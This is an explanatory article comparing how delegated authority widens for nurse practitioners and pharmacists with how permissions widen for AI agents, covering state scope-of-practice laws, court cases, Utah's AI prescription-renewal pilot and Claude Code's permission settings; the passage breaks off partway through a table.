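# How delegated authority gradually expands, from nursing scope to AI agent permissions

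## What does it mean to delegate authority, and where are its limits set?

Delegated authority is permission to act, given by someone who keeps some responsibility for the result. A physician delegates authority by letting a nurse renew prescriptions, as does a lawyer who has a paralegal (an assistant with legal training but no licence to practise law) draft a contract, or a programmer who lets software edit files and run commands. Several occupations that began by working under someone else's authority later won the right to do more with less supervision. Nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with advanced degrees, are the best-known case. In *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (2020, revised 2023), McMichael and Markowitz counted 32 states that had given nurse practitioners full practice authority, the right to assess, diagnose, treat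 and prescribe without a physician's supervision or agreement.

Nursing also has some of the most detailed rules on delegation itself. *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), adopted jointly by the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), defines delegation as letting someone perform a specific activity outside that person's routine job. The nurse stays accountable for the patient and may not delegate clinical reasoning or judgement. The delegate is responsible for doing the activity properly and may not pass it on to anyone else. Before delegating, the nurse checks that the task, circumstances, person, directions and supervision are right. The circumstances are right only if the patient's condition is stable. If it changes, the delegate must report back and the nurse must reconsider the delegation.

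### Licences and scope of practice

For many occupations, a licence sets the outer limit of authority. It is the state's permission to do work that would otherwise be an offence. According to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, West Virginia was the first state to put a strict medical licensing law into effect, in the early 1880s. The law combined educational standards for getting a licence with criminal penalties for practising without one, as licensing laws still do.

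A practitioner named Dent challenged West Virginia's licensing requirement for physicians. He had treated patients in the town of Newburg since 1876 and held a diploma from a medical college in Cincinnati. The state's Board of Health did not consider the college reputable and refused him a certificate, and he lacked the ten years' practice that would have qualified him instead. A jury convicted him and the court fined him $50. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill", so patients have to rely on a licence from a body that can judge.

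Modern statutes separate two ways of overstepping authority. Under the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, practising a licensed profession without a licence, or issuing a prescription without authority to prescribe, is "unlawful conduct", while going beyond the licence one holds is "unprofessional conduct". In the code's nursing chapter, unlicensed practice is a third-degree felony. The same chapter treats improper delegation and poor supervision as misconduct by the nurse responsible, so the rules bind the person who delegates as well as the person who acts.

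Scope of practice is the set of tasks that the law lets a licensed occupation perform. The National Governors Association's *Scope of Practice* (2022) also includes the conditions under which a professional may perform them, and most of the argument has been about one condition, supervision. State legislatures write each scope into a statute, and licensing boards add detail by rule. Physicians were the first to have their scope set by statute. *Changes in Healthcare Professions' Scope of Practice* (DeAngelis, Hatherill, Safriet and colleagues, 2006), written for six organizations of health-care regulators, explains that the early statutes defined medicine broadly enough to cover every aspect of a person's care. Each later occupation therefore had to ask for tasks that already belonged to physicians by law.

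Employers can set tighter limits than the statute but, as ANA and NCSBN point out, not looser ones. On a given day, a particular nurse may do only what the statute, the board's rules, the employer's policy and the person delegating all allow.

### Four dimensions of authority

People often speak of authority as if there were simply more or less of it. At least four things can widen, and they can widen independently:

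- the tasks allowed, such as renewing a prescription, changing the dose or starting a new drug;
- the cases covered, meaning which patients, conditions and drugs;
- the closeness of supervision, from approval before each act, through review afterwards, to no review at all;
- who answers for errors: the delegator, the delegate, an employer or a company.

State laws on nurse practitioners show that the dimensions of delegated authority can change separately, since a state can remove supervision in some cases and keep it in others. According to McMichael and Markowitz, Florida's legislature removed physician oversight in 2020, but only for nurse practitioners in primary care. Kentucky lets nurse practitioners prescribe ordinary drugs independently after four years of collaboration with a physician, but keeps oversight for controlled substances, which the law restricts because of their potential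 for abuse.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction between how much freedom a delegate has in carrying out a task and how often it is monitored. It also considers reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the effects of an action. Reversibility is a property of the task, not of the authority granted, but it affects how much supervision is sensible. Under the framework, deleting a database would call for stricter control than drafting an email.

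### One prescription under five arrangements

Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, at the same dose for two years and has run out of refills. Someone has to decide whether the drug is still working, is causing side effects, or interacts with anything the patient has since started taking. The table shows five ways to make that decision. The terms for the nurse and pharmacist are illustrative, since they vary considerably by state and by individual agreement.

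| Arrangement | Tasks allowed | Cases covered | Supervision | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician signs each renewal | Staff prepare the request; the physician decides | All the physician's patients | Physician approves every renewal beforehand | Physician |
| Nurse follows a protocol | Renew at the same dose | Patients who meet written criteria | Physician writes the criteria and takes the exceptions | Nurse for applying the protocol; physician for its content and for the patient overall |
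| Pharmacist works under a collaborative agreement | Renew and, where the agreement permits, adjust the dose | Patients and conditions that the agreement names | Physician sets the terms and reviews results from time to time | Pharmacist for the decisions; physician for the terms |
| Nurse practitioner has full practice authority | Renew, change, stop or replace the drug | Any patient within the practitioner's competence | The law requires none | Nurse practitioner |
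| AI system, final phase of Utah's pilot | Renew at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days | Utah residents with an existing prescription for a listed drug | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, after issue | The company |

When a physician delegates a task to a nurse, the main change is in supervision. The task itself hardly grows, and it covers a narrower range of cases. The nurse works from a protocol, a set of written instructions under which a delegate may act without asking about each case. The physician still exercises judgement, but does so once, before patients ask. A protocol might require a recent blood-pressure reading below a stated number and no new medicines, and the nurse sends everyone else back to the physician.

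The pharmacist works under a collaborative agreement, a contract in which a physician sets the terms on which a pharmacist or nurse practitioner may treat patients. This enlarges the task, because a pharmacist who may adjust the dose makes a clinical decision that the nurse in the second row does not. The pharmacist also carries more of the responsibility for that decision. Full practice authority changes all four dimensions at once. The nurse practitioner may do more, for more patients, with no physician in the arrangement, and is solely responsible for the outcome.

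The AI system's task is as narrow as the nurse's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for a company whose software questions patients about their health. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. Monthly sampling then begins, with difficult cases still going to a physician. The task and the list of drugs can stay the same across the three phases while supervision falls from every renewal to no more than one in ten. The list of drugs could also grow with no change in the rate of review, because the office's director may approve written amendments to the company's proposal after consulting the state's licensing division.

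The software is unlicensed, but Utah's licensing division has agreed not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against it while the company keeps to the contract. The division has also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. The company is responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and patients who are harmed keep their ordinary legal remedies. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is the nearest equivalent to a board's power to suspend a nurse practitioner's licence.

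### Authority on paper and authority in practice

The table shows authority on paper, which is what a law, contract or permission setting allows. Authority in practice is what the delegate does day to day, under the supervision actually provided. It can be broader or narrower than authority on paper.

A hospital may forbid a nurse practitioner to do things that state law permits. Payment rules can have the same effect. McMichael and Markowitz note that until 1998, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid for nurse practitioners' work only as an adjunct to a physician's. This tied them to physicians even where state law did not. Nurse practitioners may also receive less supervision than the rules require. Many states have required physicians to review or certify a share of their charts, but McMichael and Markowitz note that there is no systematic evidence that anyone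 complies. A study that compares "supervised" with "independent" states is therefore comparing legal requirements, and nobody knows how much supervision the first group received.

DeAngelis and colleagues observe that changes to a scope of practice sometimes only formally recognize what a profession already does. The date of a statute may therefore mark when an expansion of authority became visible, some time after it happened.

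The prescription renewal shows why the distinction matters to a regulator. In the proposal attached to Utah's agreement, the company argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), objecting that the state had not consulted it, wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". Both statements may well be true, because the company is describing what many clinicians do and the board is describing what they ought to do. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects would look careful compared with the practice the company describes, but it might still fall short of the board's standard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) leaned towards comparing the system with actual practice. When the office considered whether the system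 needed a patient's full medical record, it used the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew as its comparison.

### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools on someone's behalf. The agent's language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, for example to open a file, run a command or send a message. Separate software then carries out the request or refuses it, and the limits on the agent's authority apply at this step.

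Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has permission prompts, rules and modes that limit what it can do. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve the agent's next action. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets the agent take a kind of action without asking again, and a user can create one by answering a prompt with "yes, and don't ask again". A deny rule blocks an action. A permission mode sets the baseline for what runs without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses prompts. A user can also give the agent a written instruction such as "never delete anything", but Anthropic warns that written instructions influence what the model attempts without changing what the software permits.

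The long-standing computer security principle of "least privilege" limits each person or program to the access its current job needs. An agent that has to summarize a calendar should be able to read the calendar but not send email or read the payroll.

The same four dimensions apply to AI agents. Connecting an agent to an email account adds tasks, and giving it access to a second folder adds cases. An allow-rule removes supervision from one kind of action. Automatic approval, meaning any mode in which actions go ahead without a person approving each one, removes it from many kinds at once. None of these settings determines who is accountable for a mistake.

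Agent permissions differ from the limits on licensed occupations in two ways. A nurse can usually exceed a protocol and faces discipline afterwards, whereas a deny rule blocks a matching tool call before it runs. Agent permissions are also easier to widen. A programmer working alone can do so by answering one prompt, but a physician cannot widen a nurse's scope, because a legislature and a board set it.

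The central question is whether the process that widened the authority of nurse practitioners and pharmacists is now at work on AI agents, and whether similar review could govern it. Authority may widen because a delegate has shown that it can do the work, which fits what Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibration, the matching of trust to real capability. It may also widen because the supervisor is tired or short of time and has stopped checking. The records can look identical in both cases. Utah's first phase measures how often the reviewing physician agrees with the AI system, and a high figure could mean that the system is usually right or that the physician has stopped reading closely. Similarly, a programmer who approves two hundred prompts in a row before choosing "don't ask again" may have found the agent reliable or may have stopped reading the prompts.

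## How did nurse practitioners move from supervised to independent practice?

Nurse practitioners began diagnosing and treating patients before it was clear that the law allowed it. Loretta Ford, a community health nurse, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started the first training programme at the University of Colorado in 1965. Casey (2015) recounts in *Ground-breaking Nurse Practitioner Program turns 50* that nurses and physicians across the state were already running clinics for healthy babies together. Ford thought nurses could run them alone. She believed the clinics lacked physicians mainly because few wanted to work there. The programme's first graduate, Susan Stearly, went to the small town of Trinidad, Colorado. By 1973, the country had more than 65 such programmes.

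Nursing organizations, nursing teachers and some physicians resisted the idea. Its legality was also doubtful, because the early licensing statutes had reserved diagnosis and treatment for physicians. Judith Igoe, who enrolled in one of the first classes, recalled that diagnosis by anyone else "was not something people thought was legal".

### Idaho's two boards

Idaho wrote the nurse practitioner role into law in 1971, the first state to do so according to ThriveAP's *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice*, and defined it more fully in 1977. According to the Idaho Attorney General's *Attorney General Opinion No. 87-12* (1987), a nurse practitioner could perform "designated acts" of medical diagnosis and prescribing, and the state's boards of medicine and nursing had to write the list of acts together. The medical board therefore had a say in every addition. The rules in force in 1987 dated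 from February 1980, nine years after the first statute.

The opinion settled a dispute over the rules for nurse anaesthetists, who give anaesthetics during operations. The nursing board had issued the rules on its own. The medical board objected that nurse anaesthetists were nurse practitioners, whose rules required both boards' agreement. The Attorney General sided with the nursing board because nurse anaesthetists did not diagnose or prescribe and worked under the direction of a physician or dentist. He relied partly on a 1936 California decision that nurses giving anaesthetics under a surgeon's direction were not practising medicine. Nurse anaesthetists' rules were not subject to the medical board's control because they had less clinical authority than nurse practitioners. Idaho's nurse practitioners did not gain full practice authority until July 2004, according to McMichael and Markowitz.

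### Protocols and *Sermchief v. Gonzales*

Many nurses in other states worked under protocols signed by physicians. In *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983), the Missouri Supreme Court had to decide whether this was nursing or the unlicensed practice of medicine. *Court Upholds Expanded Practice Roles for Nurses*, a legal commentary published online in 2021, calls the decision the first reported court ruling on a modern nursing statute.

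Two nurses with postgraduate training in obstetrics and gynaecology worked for a non-profit agency in south-eastern Missouri that aimed its services at people on low incomes and served about 3,500 people a year. The nurses performed breast and pelvic examinations, ran laboratory tests and supplied contraceptives. They referred a patient to a physician if they found signs of a condition that the protocol listed as a reason to withhold contraceptives. Nobody alleged that either nurse had harmed anyone.

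The state medical board nevertheless threatened to take action against the nurses for practising medicine and against the physicians for helping them. The two nurses and five physicians sued before the board acted, and lost at trial. The judge found that only a medical or osteopathic graduate could interpret a pelvic examination, and that the nurses were making medical diagnoses.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It first compared Missouri's old nursing statute with the one the legislature passed in 1975. The old statute required nurses to work under a physician's supervision and direction. The new one dropped that requirement, defined nursing by the education and skill it takes, and introduced its list of examples with "including, but not limited to". The judges concluded that the legislature wanted nurses to be able to take on new functions without a new statute each time.

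The judges then reasoned that physicians had been writing protocols for nurses so widely by 1975 that legislators must have known about them, and that nothing in the statute restricted their use. They held that a nurse makes a nursing diagnosis when she looks for symptoms a physician has described in a protocol in order to give the treatment the physician has prescribed there. They added that she should refer the patient once she reaches the limit of the protocol or of her own knowledge. The medical board had disputed only the nurses' legal right to do the work, not their training or skill.

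Both parties had asked the court to draw a general line between medicine and nursing. The court declined, predicting an "avalanche" of malpractice suits over which side of the line an act fell on.

The argument about protocols matters most for understanding how authority expands. The court treated a common practice as evidence that the legislature had accepted it. It also considered it significant that nobody could find an earlier case challenging nurses for similar work, even though at least forty states had modernized their nursing laws in fifteen years. On this reasoning, a practice's legal position strengthens the longer it goes unchallenged. But the lack of a challenge may mean only that nobody with the power to object was paying attention.

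The victory did not make Missouri's nurses independent. Rathbun and Richards (1997), in *Supervising RNs and Advance Nurse Practitioners*, a guide for physicians, explained that a nurse's authority to treat patients under a protocol still came from the physician's licence. The legislature passed a law on collaborative practice in 1993, and the medical, nursing and pharmacy boards spent three years negotiating the rules. Under those rules nurse practitioners could prescribe, but not controlled substances. The physician had to:

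- work beside the nurse practitioner for a month before she moved to a separate site;
- practise within 30 miles of her by road, or 50 in an area short of health professionals;
- review her work at least every two weeks;
- see every patient with a new or significantly changed condition within two weeks.

Rathbun and Richards estimated that a nurse practitioner in family medicine would need 50 to 100 protocols, because Missouri's rules required one for each disease. The legislature had expanded nurse practitioners' tasks to include prescribing, while the boards required a good deal of supervision that the court had not asked for. McMichael and Markowitz list Missouri as not having granted full practice authority by 2022.

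### Prescribing rights, one class of drug at a time

Nurse practitioners' prescribing rights often widened by class of drug. Federal law sorts controlled substances into five schedules. No practitioner may prescribe Schedule I drugs, Schedule II includes strong opioids, and Schedule V contains the drugs with the least potential for abuse.

In Washington State, for example, nurse practitioners' prescribing authority expanded first to cover more drugs and then to require less supervision. Before August 2001 they already practised independently, but could prescribe only Schedule V and uncontrolled drugs. The state then added Schedules II to IV, but required a written agreement with a physician about when to consult on those drugs. It dropped that requirement in January 2006.

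In April 2015, Missouri's legislators were considering a smaller step, a bill to let nurse practitioners prescribe Schedule II drugs for 120 hours at a time with no refills, according to Westat's *Impact of State Scope of Practice Laws and Other Factors* (2015), a study for the federal health department. Federal law still barred nurse practitioners from prescribing buprenorphine to treat opioid addiction, even where a state let them prescribe the same drug for pain. *Nurse prescribing practices across the globe for medication-assisted treatment* notes that Congress lifted that bar in 2016.

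Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, give an idea of how common gradual change was. To measure the effect of a change in the law cleanly, they looked for states where it had happened abruptly, with one major change between 1997 and 2018 and no other significant legislation in the four years before it or the two years after. Of 29 jurisdictions with significant changes, only 14 met that test at first, and seven remained after the researchers checked the legal histories and interviewed people who knew them. Elsewhere, legislators had often added privileges one at a time over several years, such as signing death certificates or referring patients to specialists.

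### Softer supervision and required hours

Some states replaced "supervision" with "collaboration". McMichael and Markowitz treat the two as legally equivalent, because a nurse practitioner cannot work without a physician under either. But a state can loosen the collaboration requirement until there is little left to remove. Until October 2010, Maryland's nurse practitioners needed a collaborative agreement. After that, they only had to file a form naming a physician they would collaborate with, and the physician did not have to sign it. Maryland abolished the form in 2015.

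Other states kept supervision but made it temporary. The legal survey *Mapping Nurse Practitioners' Scope of Practice Laws* found that 30 states let nurse practitioners practise independently in 2019, but ten of those first required a period of oversight, from 1,040 hours to five years. This requirement places the burden of supervision on new nurse practitioners rather than the whole occupation. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners, which campaigns for full practice authority, regards required hours as a political compromise, and its *Research Snapshot* (2025) states that no evidence supports the need for them.

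Full practice authority spread slowly at first, then faster. According to McMichael and Markowitz, eight states and the District of Columbia had it by 1998. Three more states followed in the next ten years, and another twenty between July 2009 and July 2021. Westat links interest in wider authority to fears of a primary care shortage after the Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended health insurance to more people. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, also urged states to remove restrictions on nurse practitioners.

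### The Veterans Affairs rule and the pandemic

In December 2016 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a federal health system for former members of the armed forces, adopted a rule giving nurse practitioners full practice authority while they work for the VA, even in states that had not granted it. A nurse practitioner in Texas could then treat patients independently at a veterans' hospital but still needed a physician's agreement to do the same work at a private clinic. The rule excluded nurse anaesthetists, and state limits on prescribing controlled substances continued to apply.

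During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states suspended supervision or collaboration requirements by emergency order. McMichael and Markowitz exclude these measures from their classification. At least two states that had relaxed their requirements in the emergency later changed the law permanently, Massachusetts from January 2021 and New York by a 2022 statute. The waivers may have helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because New York had already reduced its requirement in 2015 to a statement that the nurse practitioner had a collaborative relationship with a physician. Congress's pandemic relief act of March 2020 also permanently let nurse practitioners certify that Medicare patients need care at home, which previously required a physician's signature.

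### Why counts of independent states disagree

AANP counted 27 states and the District of Columbia with full practice authority in November 2025, and Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* repeated that figure in its 2026 breakdown. McMichael and Markowitz's count stops at 2022 but is higher, at 32 (31 states and the District of Columbia).

Most of the gap comes from definitions. McMichael and Markowitz count a state as allowing independent practice if it does not require nurse practitioners to be supervised by or collaborate with a physician, and does not restrict their authority to prescribe. They record the month the law took effect. They read the statutes, regulations and court cases themselves because the yearly summaries that many researchers use sometimes give the date of enactment instead and miss some changes in regulations. They also record whether nurse practitioners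 could practise independently if they did not prescribe, and whether they could prescribe controlled substances.

McMichael and Markowitz apply this rule fairly generously. They count Florida, despite its limit to primary care, and Illinois, although its nurse practitioners must consult a physician before prescribing certain sedatives and opioids. AANP excludes Florida because it requires that *all* nurse practitioners in a state have the authority. It also requires that the board of nursing alone license them. McMichael and Markowitz doubt that control by the nursing board is a useful test for research on economic or health effects, though it matters to the profession.

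Sources also disagree on how to count states that require a certain number of practice hours before independence. AANP and McMichael and Markowitz both include these states, but counting only states that allowed independence from the first day of practice would have given a total of 20 in 2019 instead of 30. Totals also depend on whether a state is counted when its law passes or when it takes effect. California passed its law in 2020, but it did not take effect until 2023. *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026) counts 30 independent states by 2022, which also differs from McMichael and Markowitz's total for that year.

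Nurse practitioners can probably practice independently in 27 states and the District of Columbia, according to AANP's count, which is likely the best current figure. Wisconsin may also qualify as of September 2026. Under McMichael and Markowitz's looser rule, the laws of California, Kansas and Wisconsin would bring the total to about 35, including the District, if no state has reversed its policy.

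### Wisconsin in 2026

Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed bills to end compulsory collaboration in 2022 and 2024, then signed a third version in August 2025. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* that this version required a longer period of supervised work than the earlier bills, limited pain treatment, and banned titles that might lead patients to mistake a nurse for a physician. The Wisconsin Medical Society, which had opposed the earlier bills, became neutral. The physicians' lobby thus won conditions in return for dropping its opposition, which is consistent with AANP's account of required hours.

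Suppose a nurse practitioner owns a clinic in Wisconsin. When a new state law took effect on September 1, 2026, the state converted her old credential into a new licence, but her authority to treat patients did not change that day. To work without a collaborating physician or dentist, she has to show the Board of Nursing 3,840 hours of work as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in her advanced role, with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months. She also needs malpractice insurance and has to pay into a state fund for injured patients. If the board approves her application, it marks the approval on her licence. She could be disciplined if she ends her collaborative agreement before the board approves her application.

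With that approval, state law no longer requires her to have an agreement for ordinary primary care. She generally still has to work with a pain specialist if she uses invasive techniques to treat pain outside a hospital setting. Her employer, if she has one, can also require an agreement.

She also has to consider Medicare, which covers a nurse practitioner's services only if she performs them in collaboration with a physician. The law firm Hall Render, whose advice Reynolds reports, says it is unclear whether the federal agency that runs Medicare will accept Wisconsin's new law as meeting that condition or treat the state as having no law on collaboration. Private insurers may have similar requirements. Until this is clearer, the firm advised clinics to revise their agreements rather than end them. Our clinic owner could therefore be licensed to practise independently and still keep a physician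 under contract so that she can bill for a third of her patients.

Medicare's payment rules, which state legislatures cannot change, also give clinics a financial reason to keep physicians involved. Medicare pays 85% of the physician's rate when a nurse practitioner bills in her own name. It pays the full rate when her work is "incident to" a physician's, meaning that she works under direct supervision and her work is an integral but incidental part of the physician's own service.

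### Georgia in 2026

Authority can also shrink while the statute stays the same. Georgia requires nurse practitioners to have a supervising physician, and many clinics owned by nurse practitioners had been paying one, often through a company that arranged the supervision. In 2026 the Georgia Composite Medical Board reinterpreted the law to bar nurse practitioners and their clinics from paying physicians for this service, according to WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026). "Nobody's going to consult for free," said Robin Pingeton, a nurse practitioner who owns a clinic. Nurse practitioners who protested in Atlanta in June said the board had changed its reading after 15 years and rural clinics might close. The board acknowledged "significant questions and concerns" and planned to discuss the matter at its next meeting, but reminded licence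 holders that they still had to comply with the law.

The new interpretation made the required supervision much harder to obtain. Although it did not reduce the treatments nurse practitioners could give or the patients they could see, it could still stop a clinic from operating. Nurse practitioners were vulnerable because their authority depended on a relationship whose terms a medical board could reinterpret. Long use had counted in the nurses' favour in *Sermchief*, but it did not guarantee that the board would leave the Georgia clinics' arrangement alone.

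### What nurse practitioners did with the authority

State law affects how independently nurse practitioners work. In *State full practice authority regulations and nurse practitioner practice autonomy*, Slade, DePriest and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2018 national survey of 20,830 nurse practitioners. Those in states with full practice authority were more than twice as likely to work in a clinic with no physician on site, and twice as likely to have no physician collaborator. Differences on four other measures of autonomy were smaller. Differences were larger in states that had granted the authority more than ten years earlier, so practice may take years to change after the law does.

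Prescribing rights seem to matter more to nurse practitioners' autonomy than the formal right to practise independently. Park, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *To What Extent Are State Scope of Practice Laws Related to Nurse Practitioners...*, compared states that restricted both practice and prescribing with states that restricted only prescribing. Nurse practitioners reported nearly the same autonomy in both, but more in states where they could also prescribe independently. In primary care, a nurse practitioner who needs a physician's involvement to prescribe cannot finish many consultations alone, which may explain the difference. Autonomy also varied among nurse practitioners working under the same kind of law, which suggests that other factors affect it too.

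Employers appear to be a large part of the reason nurse practitioners have practice agreements that their state does not require. AANP pooled surveys from 2016 to 2024, covering 7,251 full-time nurse practitioners in states with full practice authority. In states without required hours, 32% still had a practice agreement with a physician or other provider. In states with required hours, 54% did, partly because some were still completing them. In the 2024 survey, about three-quarters or more of those with agreements in each group said their employer required one, and far fewer named state law. AANP warns that its sample may not represent every state, but only a very large bias could account for the 32% who had agreements their state did not require.

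Agreements were less common in states that had had full practice authority for longer. Among states without required hours, 55% of nurse practitioners had an agreement in states within their first five years of full practice authority, compared with 31% in states with more than ten years. Because these are different states, the gap may partly reflect what kinds of state acted early.

Westat's analysis of Medicare claims is a useful check on the surveys because it does not rely on self-reports. In 2004, 2008 and 2012, nurse practitioners billed for a larger share of patients' first visits in states with less restrictive laws. But their share did not grow faster in the states that loosened their laws during those years. The less restrictive states may have differed from the start, or eight years may have been too short for clinics to change how they worked. Location was a stronger predictor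 than the law for most of the outcomes Westat studied in a separate 2012 survey. Rural nurse practitioners were far more likely to work in primary care and had more autonomy.

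## How did pharmacists gain the power to vaccinate and prescribe?

Pharmacists gained authority in smaller pieces than nurse practitioners did. A legislature would add one vaccine, one drug or one age group, then add another a few years later. The earliest powers still depended on physicians. In 1979, Washington became the first state to let pharmacists prescribe under collaborative agreements, as Garbato recounts in *Washington*.

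*Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* (Adams, 2020) reports that 49 states and the District of Columbia allowed such agreements by 2020. They were less common in neighbourhood pharmacies than in hospitals and clinics. A pharmacist had to find a willing physician, who might see her as a competitor. Many of the later laws gave pharmacists few tasks that they could not already have done under an agreement, but removed the need for a physician's consent.

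### Vaccines, starting with flu

Pharmacist vaccination also began in Washington State. Jackie Gardner and a colleague named Downing, both pharmacists connected with the University of Washington, found that most counties were well short of their vaccination targets, especially for older people. They enrolled pharmacists in training run by the federal Centers for Disease Control. University of Washington Magazine's *UW writes the prescription for future of pharmacy* credits their work with making Washington the first state to let pharmacists give flu shots and other vaccines. A regular training programme started there in 1994.

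Other states followed within a decade. Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that by July 2004 pharmacists were vaccinating in 41 states and about 10,000 had trained to do so, and that they gave more than a million flu shots the following season. They usually worked under a protocol agreed with a physician or a state health department, which specified which vaccines they could give and to which patients.

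Maryland expanded both the list of vaccines pharmacists could give and the age range they could vaccinate. At first, they could give adults vaccines against flu, pneumococcal disease and shingles. After the 2009 flu pandemic, the state let them give flu vaccine to anyone aged nine or older, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). States separately loosened supervision, and by July 2016, 17 of them let pharmacists give at least some vaccines without a protocol or prescription, though Pharmacy Times' *Authority and Scope of Vaccination* notes that New Hampshire limited this to vaccines against the same three diseases.

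By about 2018 pharmacists could give flu shots in every state, but rules on other vaccines and minimum ages still varied widely. Drug Topics' *State Laws and Vaccination Services* cites a survey in which 73% of community pharmacies offered vaccination, but only a quarter of those offered anything beyond flu. Many pharmacies were not using all their authority. At the same time, the large chains had made vaccination training compulsory for their pharmacists, so work that the profession had sought permission to do had become a condition of employment there.

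### The 2020 emergency and its extensions

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act lets the federal health secretary protect people from lawsuits when they provide named treatments or vaccines in a health emergency. It can also override state law. In 2020 the secretary used it to let pharmacists who met certain federal requirements give recommended vaccines to children aged 3 to 18, regardless of state rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2*, the order covered childhood vaccines in general because the secretary feared that falling vaccination rates would lead to more infectious disease.

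The public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but HHS extended part of this authority through 2024, letting pharmacists, interns and technicians continue to give COVID-19 vaccines, flu vaccines and COVID-19 tests. In December 2024, it extended the same authority through 2029. The American Health Law Association's *HHS Extends PREP Act Immunity for COVID Vaccines* quotes the department's reason, that COVID-19 still posed a "credible risk of a future public health emergency".

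The profession had asked for the extension through 2029. The National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent pharmacies, wrote in *PREP Act amendments for pharmacists’ vaccine and testing authority extended through 2029* (2024) that it had been "instrumental" in the decision. The American Pharmacists Association wants Congress to make the authority permanent. Neither extension covers other childhood vaccines, so the authority to give them appears to have returned to state law, which would restore an earlier limit.

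Withdrawing the rest would affect far more people than it would have in 2019. HHS once estimated that about one in five vaccinated adults got their vaccine at a pharmacy. According to Adams, pharmacies gave a third of flu vaccines in one season before the pandemic. UConn's *PREP Act Extension* (2025), a training course, gives recent estimates of 64% for adult flu vaccines and almost 90% for COVID-19 vaccines. The three sources measure slightly different things, but the growth is too large for those differences to explain.

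### Minor illness, and Idaho's move from a list to a standard

States have let pharmacists prescribe without an individual physician's agreement in two main ways. A state agency can publish a protocol that any qualified pharmacist may follow, or the law can let pharmacists prescribe certain classes of drug independently. New York still keeps the list short. Under a standing order, its pharmacists may supply named vaccines for adults, seven days of HIV drugs after a possible exposure, and hormonal contraceptives (Jennifer Adams, *Empowering Pharmacy Personnel*, 2026).

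Idaho began in much the same way. From at least 1998, its pharmacists could "initiate and modify drug therapy management" under a protocol with a physician or other prescriber. At first the prescriber had to refer each patient, but the state later allowed agreements that covered a whole group of patients. In 2011 the pharmacy board asked the legislature to let pharmacists prescribe vaccines for people aged 12 or over, and fluoride supplements, without an agreement. Supporters pointed to the 2009 flu pandemic and the state's low vaccination rate, and a dentist argued for the fluoride supplements.

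People outside pharmacy proposed the next two additions. A legislator brought the bill on drugs that reverse opioid overdoses in 2015, and a food-allergy group brought the one on epinephrine injectors in 2016. Pharmacists also gained the authority to vaccinate children from age six in 2016. Early in 2017 the legislature added tuberculosis skin tests and drugs that help people stop smoking. Committee members hearing the smoking bill asked what else pharmacists could prescribe and remarked that the process had become piecemeal.

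A group of legislators from both parties responded with the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 191* (2017). It let the pharmacy board add drugs by rule, without a new statute each time, for conditions that met any one of four tests:

- they "do not require a new diagnosis", as when a patient already known to have diabetes needs a statin;
- they are "minor and generally self-limiting", such as a cold sore;
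- a simple test that federal law exempts from most laboratory rules can guide the decision, as with flu;
- the pharmacist judges that the patient would be in danger without the drug, in which case she may supply only enough to last until another provider can see the patient.

The board could not add controlled, compounded or biological drugs. A shortage of physicians helped the bill. Idaho State University's *Idaho considering legislation to further expand pharmacists' health care role* reported that the state had 66 primary care physicians per 100,000 people, compared with 81 nationally. It also reported that a House committee had backed the bill unanimously.

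The board's rules took effect in July 2018 and added more than 20 categories of drug and device. The board decided against requiring a residency or specialist certificate because such requirements had sharply reduced take-up in other states, and it saw little connection between hospital ward training and assessing a cold sore. Instead, pharmacists had to follow an assessment protocol based on clinical guidelines and inform the patient's primary care provider. The board knew of no other health profession in Idaho with either duty. Under the board's template protocols, a pharmacist should refer a patient with flu symptoms whose blood oxygen is below 90%, and a pharmacy that cannot measure oxygen should not prescribe for flu.

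Pharmacies also profit from the drugs they sell, which gives pharmacists a reason to overprescribe. Idaho's board made it an offence to promote unnecessary treatment and required electronic records that insurers could use in their checks. The state already let physicians both prescribe and dispense, so the conflict of interest was not new.

In 2019 the legislature stopped requiring a board rule for each drug. LegiScan's *ID H0182* (2019) records votes of 66–0 in the House and 33–0 in the Senate. The table shows the wording from the first agreements to the present law.

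| Year | What a pharmacist could prescribe | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Drugs covered by a protocol with a prescriber | The prescriber's agreement |
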